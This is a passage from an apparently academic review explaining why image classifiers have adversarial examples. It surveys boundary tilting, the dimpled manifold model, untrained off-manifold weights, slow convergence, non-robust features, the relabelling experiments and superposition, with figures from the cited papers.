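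Regularisation prevented strong tilting only when the classifier worked on raw pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first divided each pixel by its standard deviation, faint pixels at the edge of the picture counted as much as those in the digit. The resulting SVM made slightly fewer errors on new digits (1.2%), but its deviation angle was about 86 degrees, and changing pixels outside the digit could change its answer. They also tried whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every principal direction. The resulting classifier had a 1.5% error rate and a deviation angle indistinguishable from 90 degrees, and a perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Deep networks apply most of their weights to transformed features, so penalising those weights may also fail to protect the networks.

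Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a nonlinear version of this overfitting. If so, more training data should help, but Stutz and colleagues found that training on more images hardly protected networks from ordinary attacks.

### Clinging and dimpling

The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues describes how a curved boundary might approach the data during training. In a three-dimensional illustration, natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue points arranged like the squares of a chessboard. A network can separate the colors with a boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, passing slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones, whereas a boundary made of vertical walls would have to wind around every square.

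Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, called clinging, nearly all of the boundary's movement is towards the sheet. Suppose the random initial boundary runs well above part of the sheet, so that the network labels everything there blue. The blue points are already labelled correctly and have little influence, while each red point produces an update that pulls the boundary down. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue points pull it up. In the second, slower phase, called dimpling, the boundary bends just enough to put each cluster on the correct side. If the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough, which makes training easier. But the same steepness means that a small vertical step can change an image's label.

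In this model, the shortest way across the boundary is off the manifold, so perturbations look like noise rather than the target class. Shamir and colleagues point out that the choice of norm also contributes. An L∞ attack changes every value by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, so it fills the whole image with uniform speckle. L2-bounded perturbations are concentrated on and around the object.

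Both phases appeared in a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units, trained separately on points along a line in a plane and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the decision boundary came very close to the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then developed dimples. In the three-dimensional case, training the network on adversarial examples made the dimples deeper.

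Shamir and colleagues could not draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so they measured its average distance from the test images while training a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their account, but the curve does not show whether the boundary follows the manifold. The distance was also small before training, which they attribute to the high dimension of the space. The boundary's clinging to the manifold can therefore be only part of the reason it is close to the data.

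The low-dimensional demonstrations may also be a poor guide to images, because their data have only one off-manifold direction. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with circles, attacks strongly favoured off-manifold directions at a codimension of 1 but not at 500. For real images, gradients are large and point roughly off the manifold, as the model predicts, but the perturbations that Shamir and colleagues measured on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular to the manifold than random directions are.

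The boundary's closeness to the manifold also does not explain the on-manifold attacks of Xiao and colleagues. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it.

The model also depends on how the classes are arranged. Shamir and colleagues mention an artificial, linearly separable dataset for which the adversarial perturbations ran entirely along the manifold. So a network may need dimples only when the classes are hard to separate along the manifold.

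### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that large off-manifold gradients arise in a simple case. Their data lie in a flat subspace with k of the n input dimensions, and their network has one layer of m hidden units:

N(x) = u₁·σ(w₁·x) + u₂·σ(w₂·x) + … + uₘ·σ(wₘ·x)

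Here σ is the ReLU function, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Each entry of the weights wᵢ starts as a random number with variance 1/n. The output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed.

For a training input x with label y (+1 or −1) and logistic loss L, the gradient with respect to the weights of an active unit is

∂L/∂wᵢ = L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · x

For an inactive unit it is zero. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. After any number of steps,

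wᵢ(end) = wᵢ(start) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cᵣxᵣ

where x₁ to xᵣ are the training inputs and c₁ to cᵣ are numbers. If all the inputs lie in the subspace, so does their weighted sum. The component of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.

For example, if the data lie on the line with direction (0.8, 0.6), a unit with starting weights (1, 2) has a weight component of 2 along the line and 1 perpendicular to it. Training can change the component along the line to any value, but it never changes the perpendicular component, which affects the output only for inputs off the line.

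Melamed and colleagues calculated how strongly these leftover weights make the output respond. If a share a of the hidden units is active at an input in the subspace, the off-manifold component of the input gradient has a length of at least

√( a(n − k) / 2n )

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16). A similar proof gives an upper bound of twice this length. For a CIFAR-10-sized input with k = 20 and half the units active, the length is between 0.5 and 1. With k = 1,536, half the dimensions, it would be between 0.35 and 0.71. The gradient thus grows with the codimension, but only as the square root of its share of all dimensions. For images this share is close to 1 already, so the exact dimension of the manifold hardly matters.

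If the output at an image is 1 and the slope stays the same, an off-manifold step of length 1 to 2 brings the output to zero. That step is short compared with the image itself, which has a length of about √3,072, or 55, if its values are all around 1. Outputs at the least confident training images stay modest because the logistic loss becomes almost flat once an image is on the correct side of the boundary, so training nearly stops.

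A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the label will change, because units can switch on or off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore also constructed a perturbation that provably changes the label. They add the leftover weights of the units that count towards one class and subtract those of the units that count towards the other. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so this sum has a positive dot product with the weights of the units it adds and a negative one with those of the units it subtracts. The direction is the same for every image, except that its sign is reversed between the two classes.

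The proof requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²n). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this allows at most 8 hidden units, and for inputs the size of ImageNet images, about 200. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of the proof technique. The theorem about the gradient applies to any number of hidden units.

This explanation points to two remedies. The first is to start with smaller weights, since weights a tenth as large make the off-manifold gradient a tenth as large. The second is weight decay, which multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength, while the training data restore the weights that the network needs. Weight decay can be very slow. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier for 40 epochs, or 12,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Over that many steps,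 the leftover weights shrink by only about 1%.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, which their theorems do not cover. They used random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. The smaller they made the first layer's initial weights, the longer a perturbation had to be to change the predicted label, both for attacks restricted to off-manifold directions and for unrestricted ones. The length needed for attacks within the data subspace hardly changed. Reducing sensitivity to off-manifold changes therefore made the network harder to attack overall, which is good evidence that this sensitivity causes much of the vulnerability on such data.

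Natural images fit the assumption of a flat subspace only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 98 principal directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. The images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training changes the weights there too. Curvature also reduces the number of directions with leftover weights. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points span a plane, so training on them can change the weights in two dimensions. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues span all 500 dimensions, so training can change the weights in every direction, yet networks trained on them had adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

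### Slow learning where the data vary little

In directions where the data vary only slightly, gradient descent does adjust the weights, but slowly. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), networks can be vulnerable because training stops before they have finished learning in these directions. The paper calls these directions "off-manifold" and those in which the data vary a lot "on-manifold".

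An earlier version, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Every bird has a beak and no insect does. A classifier that relies mainly on wing length, with a small correction for the beak, can label every animal correctly while its boundary passes very close to some of them. A boundary based mainly on the beak would be much farther from those animals.

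Gradient descent learns about wing length first because it uses the same step size in all directions. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss in a given direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. Steps much longer than the inverse of the largest curvature overshoot, so the direction with the most variance limits the step size for all the others. Haldar and colleagues analysed logistic regression and a two-layer network without ReLUs, and found that the number of steps needed to learn the high-variance weights does not depend on how much less the data vary in other directions. For the low-variance weights, the number grows as the square of the ratio of the larger standard deviation to the smaller. If the standard deviation is a hundred times smaller in some direction, learning the weights there takes about ten thousand times as many steps.

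This is hard to detect from the training loss. If the classes overlap by a share ν in the high-variance directions, the loss soon falls to about ν·ln 2, which is close to the minimum achievable with those directions alone. With an overlap of 1%, the loss is about 0.007, so training appears to be complete. Any further improvement depends on the slow directions. If the classes do not overlap in the high-variance directions, those directions are enough for a good boundary, and gradient descent finds it quickly.

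Haldar and colleagues plotted the decision boundary of a network trained on two-dimensional data with such an overlap. Accuracy was 100% from the hundredth epoch on, but the boundary kept moving away from the data long afterwards.

They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for up to 1,000 epochs without adversarial examples. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but robust accuracy under PGD kept rising. It rose faster when they combined Adam, a common optimiser, with KFAC, a second-order method. Second-order methods divide the gradient by the curvature, so they take longer steps where the loss is flat. KFAC estimates the curvature separately for each layer to reduce computation.

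| Dataset | L∞ budget | Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Earlier results for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Adam and KFAC, 1,000 epochs | About 80% | 3.5% with ordinary training |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | Adam and KFAC, 1,000 epochs | About 40% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adam, 4,000 epochs | About 60% | 0% with ordinary training, 47% with adversarial training |

Long training may have disabled the attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment without moving the boundary, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary training can beat adversarial training if it goes on long enough. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes the loss gradient at confidently classified images vastly smaller. Once the correct class's score leads by more than about 100, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction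 to follow. The 2024 version reports only PGD attacks. An attack that uses the differences between scores instead of the loss would show whether the boundary had moved.

Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of images, did not become more robust with longer training. Haldar and colleagues explain that such networks tend towards a uniform margin, with all training points about equally far from the boundary, rather than the largest possible margin for the closest points. Since ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, this could be why the CIFAR-10 distance that Shamir and colleagues measured never recovered. But batch normalisation may also limit the growth of the scores, in which case it would only have kept the attack working.

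### Too much learning or too little

Tanay and Griffin's classifiers put too much weight on low-variance directions, while Haldar and colleagues argue that networks put too little weight on them. Both can be right, for different data. Suppose that the classes overlap somewhat in a high-variance feature, and that a second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.01 within each class. The outcome depends on how far apart the class averages are in the second feature:

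- If the averages are equal, the feature is pure noise. Any weight on it fits accidents of the sample and brings the boundary closer to the data, so regularisation helps and longer training does harm.
- If the averages are 1 apart, the best boundary lies 0.5 from each of them. The classifier needs a large weight on the feature, and stopping early leaves the boundary too close to the points in the overlap.
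- If the averages are 0.1 apart, the feature still separates the classes almost perfectly, but a boundary that relies on it can be at most 0.05 from each average. An accurate classifier is then easy to attack even if it neither overfits nor stops early.

The experiment with 3s and 7s suggests that, for linear classifiers, those digits are closer to the first case. Weakening an SVM's regularisation has much the same effect as training a logistic regression for longer, since both approach the boundary with the largest margin. Haldar and colleagues expect robustness at that limit, but in Tanay and Griffin's experiment the deviation angle rose to 83 degrees as regularisation weakened. The largest-margin boundary stays as far as possible from the closest training points, but it may come much closer to typical images as a result. Convolutional networks may separate the digits by a wider margin,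 so the result doesn't refute the explanation for those networks. But training to completion does not, in general, make a classifier robust. Gilmer and colleagues saw a network that started without errors acquire adversarial examples as training continued.

| Explanation | Variation of the data in the directions concerned | Expected effect of longer training | Expected remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
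| Boundary tilting | Slight, and mostly noise | The boundary moves closer | Stronger regularisation, on pixel values |
| Dimpled manifold | Slight or none, with classes interleaved along the manifold | Little change after the first epochs | Adversarial training, which deepens the dimples |
| Leftover weights | None | The leftover weights stay the same | Smaller initial weights or weight decay |
| Slow convergence | Slight, but informative about the class | The boundary moves away | Longer training or second-order methods |

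### Where gradient descent ends up

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions and not others when many fit the training data. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the largest margin. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) summarises a weaker result for ReLU networks, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once every training point is on the correct side, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps approaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for making the weights as small as possible, subject to every training point having a score of at least 1 for its own label.

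In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weights, so small weights guarantee a large distance. Small weights don't guarantee this in a network with several layers, where whether the implicit bias helps depends on the data and the architecture. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that training leads to robust solutions for clustered data when the units use powers of the ReLU function. Melamed and colleagues cite an opposite result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, who proved that when ordinary ReLU networks are trained on nearly perpendicular points, every solution the idealised method can reach is vulnerable to small perturbations.

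Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied classes that consist of several clusters, each with its own distinguishing feature. A robust network could use separate units to recognise each cluster, but they proved that the bias of gradient descent leads each hidden unit to learn an average of the cluster centres. They also found this averaging in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

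Averaging is harmful because it lets small changes along many directions add up. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A classifier that adds up all the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other gives an input at a cluster centre a score of 1 or −1. An attacker can subtract a hundredth of every centre in the input's class and add a hundredth of every centre in the other class. Each change moves the score by 0.01, so together they bring it to zero with a perturbation of length only 0.1. A classifier that compared the input with each centre separately would withstand perturbations of length up to about 0.71. The attack uses directions that the classifier learned in training rather than ones that training neglected.

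Even if the implicit bias favours a robust solution, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with a single input, two hidden ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. They proved that gradient descent approaches this boundary, but that for almost all starting weights the error after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. If the boundary is off by 0.1 after a thousand steps, halving the error takes about a million steps in total, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10³⁰.

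The boundary's position is a fraction whose denominator is the difference between the two units' weights. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as ln t because the loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Training therefore never corrects the initial imbalance between the units, but the imbalance affects the boundary's position less as the weights grow. This resembles the leftover weights in high-dimensional networks, except that here the effect eventually fades.

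Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain this small network, but the claim is unproven. Linear classifiers can be trained with faster methods, such as scaling the step size by the training loss, which makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/t. In a ReLU network, the resulting long steps can overshoot and switch units off permanently. The theorem also does not cover Adam, which Haldar and colleagues used in their experiments and which may have a different implicit bias.

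## Which features the small changes act on

Accounts of training describe where the decision boundary runs, but not how a perturbation changes the information a network uses. One explanation is that perturbations reverse faint patterns that predict the class of natural images. Another is that networks are vulnerable to perturbations because they store many features in few dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

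### Patterns that predict the class and reverse easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. The paper considers two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and scales every feature to have average 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero.
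- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image, so that E[min y·f(x + δ)] is above zero.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that average below zero.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image is 0.01 higher or lower than average, following a fixed pattern of signs in one class and the reverse pattern in the other. Each value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the pattern is too faint to see. Adding up the values with the pattern's signs gives about +31 for one class and −31 for the other, while the noise in the sum is only about 11. The sign of the sum therefore identifies the class 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the sum by 96, from +31 to −65. If f(x) is the sum scaled to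 unit variance and y is the class label (+1 or −1), the attack lowers the average of y·f(x) from 0.94 to −2.0, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

The attack's small changes add up as they would in any linear score, but here the weights match a pattern in the data. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that a network can be vulnerable without overfitting or learning anything false about the data.

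They also analysed two normally distributed classes, where the best classifier weights each measurement by its average difference divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They are equally informative, but the best classifier gives the smaller one ten times the weight. It is right 99.8% of the time, and a typical point lies 0.2 from its boundary. A classifier that uses only the larger measurement is right 97.7% of the time, about two percentage points less, but a typical point lies 1.0 from its boundary, five times as far.

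To test whether vulnerability depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took another image at random, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image, and gave it the training image's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate on normal test images and fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but barely robust.

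Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues concluded in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that no architecture or training method produces vulnerability on every dataset. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful nonrobust features are common in medical images, and uses adversarial training to measure how performance changes as networks rely less on these features.

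### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence for non-robust features is an experiment in which a network learns to classify natural images from a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on normal images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class on the list. (A random choice occasionally gives the true class.)
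3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "frog", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

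| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained under the fixed rule reached 43.7% accuracy, which means that the perturbation towards "frog" contained something that also helps to recognise real frogs. If the perturbations had no connection with the classes, this network should have been wrong almost every time, because the visible content of its training pictures would have led it to label dogs as frogs. The network trained on random targets should have been right about 10% of the time.

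This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations are meaningless off-manifold noise. The leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied make a network sensitive to directions in which natural images do not vary. An attacker could use those directions to mark each altered image with its new label, and a second network could learn to predict the labels from the marks. But natural test images have no such marks, so this would not help the second network classify them. Engstrom and colleagues make the same argument about any feature that affects a network's output without helping to classify new images.

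However, the experiment does not show that most of the perturbation is informative. In the autoencoder measurements, only about 3% of the squared length of a CIFAR-10 perturbation lay along the manifold. The new network could have learned from a small informative component even if the rest of the perturbation was noise.

### Leaked cues and copied boundaries

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features also carry information about the labels in the version with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels break its connection with the classes, but the attacker raises it in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it in every image labelled "dog", which creates a faint but correct connection. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the altered CIFAR-10 images, and it reached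 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set. With targets set by the fixed rule, the same method gave 6.8%, below the 10% expected by chance. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from random targets.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered images and wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that both this experiment and the one with perturbations are forms of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs, including its mistakes. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network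 trained on those pictures and labels classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation works here because the first network has learned something useful. If it associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network can learn the same association and apply it to real frogs. Wallace's result doesn't explain the version with fixed targets. His wrong labels contain information because they depend on how the first network classifies each picture. Under a fixed rule, the label depends only on the true class, so the information about how to recognise frogs has to come from the perturbation.

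Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment geometrically, using their model's dimpled decision boundary. Suppose that natural images lie on a flat sheet and that the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. An attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε, and the experimenter swaps their labels. When a second network trains on the altered images, its boundary first closely follows the warped sheet, then bends to pass ε below the images now labelled "cat" and ε above those now labelled "guacamole". This puts the boundary in the same place as the first network's, so the second network classifies the original images correctly.

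This account does not require a faint pattern in natural images, though Shamir and colleagues say it may be compatible with one. The account does depend on the second boundary staying within ε of the altered images. A flat boundary along the original sheet would separate the altered images just as well and stay 2ε away from all of them. It would also run through the natural images, so the second network could not classify them reliably. The account therefore holds only if training favors the closer, more curved boundary.

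### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain almost nothing that another could learn from. He trained ten more networks on the same task, and changed PGD to minimise

J(f, x, target) + average of J(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, f₁ to f₁₀ are the other ten, and y is the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct one. Any change that looks like the target class to networks in general raises the second term, so the search favours weaknesses peculiar to f.

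Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with the next class on the list as the target. The budgets were 8/255 for L∞ attacks and 2.5 for L2 attacks.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Transfers to a new network | Clean accuracy after training on altered images | Accuracy on test images with shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
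| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column gives the share of clean test images that the new network assigned to the next class on the list. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the network mostly learned from the visible content to call dogs frogs. With ordinary PGD, it learned a mixture of both rules. Engstrom and colleagues reported that networks in their version of the experiment favoured the non-robust features over the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's version this was true only for L2 attacks.

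Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data has no non-robust features by any sensible definition. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per value on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per value then fooled it on almost every test image, although it had been robust after one epoch. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's finding that fitting noise can tilt a linear classifier's boundary towards the data.

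Ilyas and colleagues accept that such errors exist, and claim only that networks relying on non-robust features would still be vulnerable without them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features.

Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that every robust feature has a corresponding function that agrees with it on all natural images but changes sharply just off the manifold. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its weakness has nothing to do with the data. For example, f might be "furriness plus z", where z is zero on every natural image and easy to change. The definition therefore doesn't separate patterns in the data from off-manifold errors, but the fixed-rule experiment does. An attack on f would change z but not the fur, so a network trained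 on the altered images would associate fur with the wrong class and fail on clean images.

### More features than dimensions

Research on superposition uses "feature" for something that a network represents internally, such as the presence of an ear or the language of a text. Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the activations are approximately

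h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer stores more than d features in overlapping directions, and each feature's strength can still be recovered approximately as long as only a few features are active at a time. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final layer of 512 dimensions.

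To read the strength of feature j, the network projects the activations onto its direction. If all directions have length 1, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted contribution of other active features.

In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04. Suppose 500 features overlap with "dog" by +0.04 and another 500 by −0.04. A natural photograph without a dog might activate 20 of these 1,000 features at a full strength of 1. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving interference of about √20 × 0.04, or 0.18, in the "dog" reading. The network can ignore this by subtracting a threshold of 0.5 from every reading.

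An attacker might instead activate all 500 features with a positive overlap at a strength of only 0.05. Each adds 0.002 to the "dog" reading, and together they add

500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1.0

which is as much as a real dog would add. If the attacker instead picked 500 of the thousand features at random and activated them just as weakly, the reading would typically change by only about 0.03.

The calculation is the same as in the linear explanation, with activations in place of pixel changes and overlaps in place of weights. The attacker still has to produce the activations by changing pixels, so the earlier layers must be sensitive too. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect can build up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They also suggest that perturbations look like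 noise because most of the activated features are connected to the target class only by an overlapping direction.

Stevinson and colleagues say that such perturbations generally lead off the data manifold because natural images do not activate features in these combinations, though they did not measure this. If they are right, the unusual combination causes both the error and the departure from the manifold.

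### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks with 100 input features and 20 hidden units, a design that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The network compresses the input x to Wx and tries to reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. A stored feature's direction has a length of about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of stored features per dimension. Any value above 1 means superposition.

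When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, so training stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition, training 30 networks with each feature active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input and measured the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the features formed pairs with opposite directions. A likely reason for the dip is that activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

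Rarer features also change the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this cannot explain the trend, because fewer active units leave fewer paths for a perturbation, which should make attacks harder. They also tested causation in the opposite direction by training networks on equal parts clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the examples they examined, interference was about twice as strong in the ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably also matters.

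*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of network but made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training removed all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

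The result connects the two explanations, but the feature strengths Elimadi chose make it unsurprising. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, which depends mainly on the strong features. The budget was therefore several times larger than any weak feature's value, so an attacker could easily overwhelm the weak features. The experiment also used a reconstruction task, so it does not test whether the weak features help predict a class.

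Nobody has a complete list of the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They applied these to versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

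The activations of robust networks are easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the activations may vary in fewer directions, which would also explain the result. The experiment also tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because no one can yet change superposition directly in a large network.

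They also counted the active dictionary features in 100,000 images. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD examples activated 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. FGSM examples, however, activated only 128.

### How overlaps determine the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues designed an artificial task in which the correct answer is known after any perturbation. Each input consists of blocks of numbers, one block per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input to h = Wₑx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes a score for each class c as w_c·h. To move an input from class s to class t with an L2 budget, the best perturbation is

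δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacker should change each input value in proportion to the overlap between that value's internal direction and the difference between the two class directions. For example, suppose that in two dimensions each class's inputs and score share a direction, which is (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the class 3 inputs. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers those inputs by 1.41 for every 1.0 that it adds to the class 2 inputs. Interference lets evidence for class 3 affect the choice between classes 1 and 2, even though it should have no effect.

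The table compares this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. A cosine similarity of 1 means identical directions, and random perturbations scored 0.

| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine similarity with PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

The close match is weak evidence for superposition as the cause. These networks are linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so it would match the formula in any linear network, with or without overlapping features.

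Removing the superposition is a better test. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget produced an adversarial example, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. In this setting, superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples.

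Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be vulnerable to small coordinated changes without compressing features. The softmax regression model that failed on 99.9% of digits under FGSM has 784 inputs, ten classes and no hidden layer in which to compress features.

### When networks share their weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of perturbations between networks to non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

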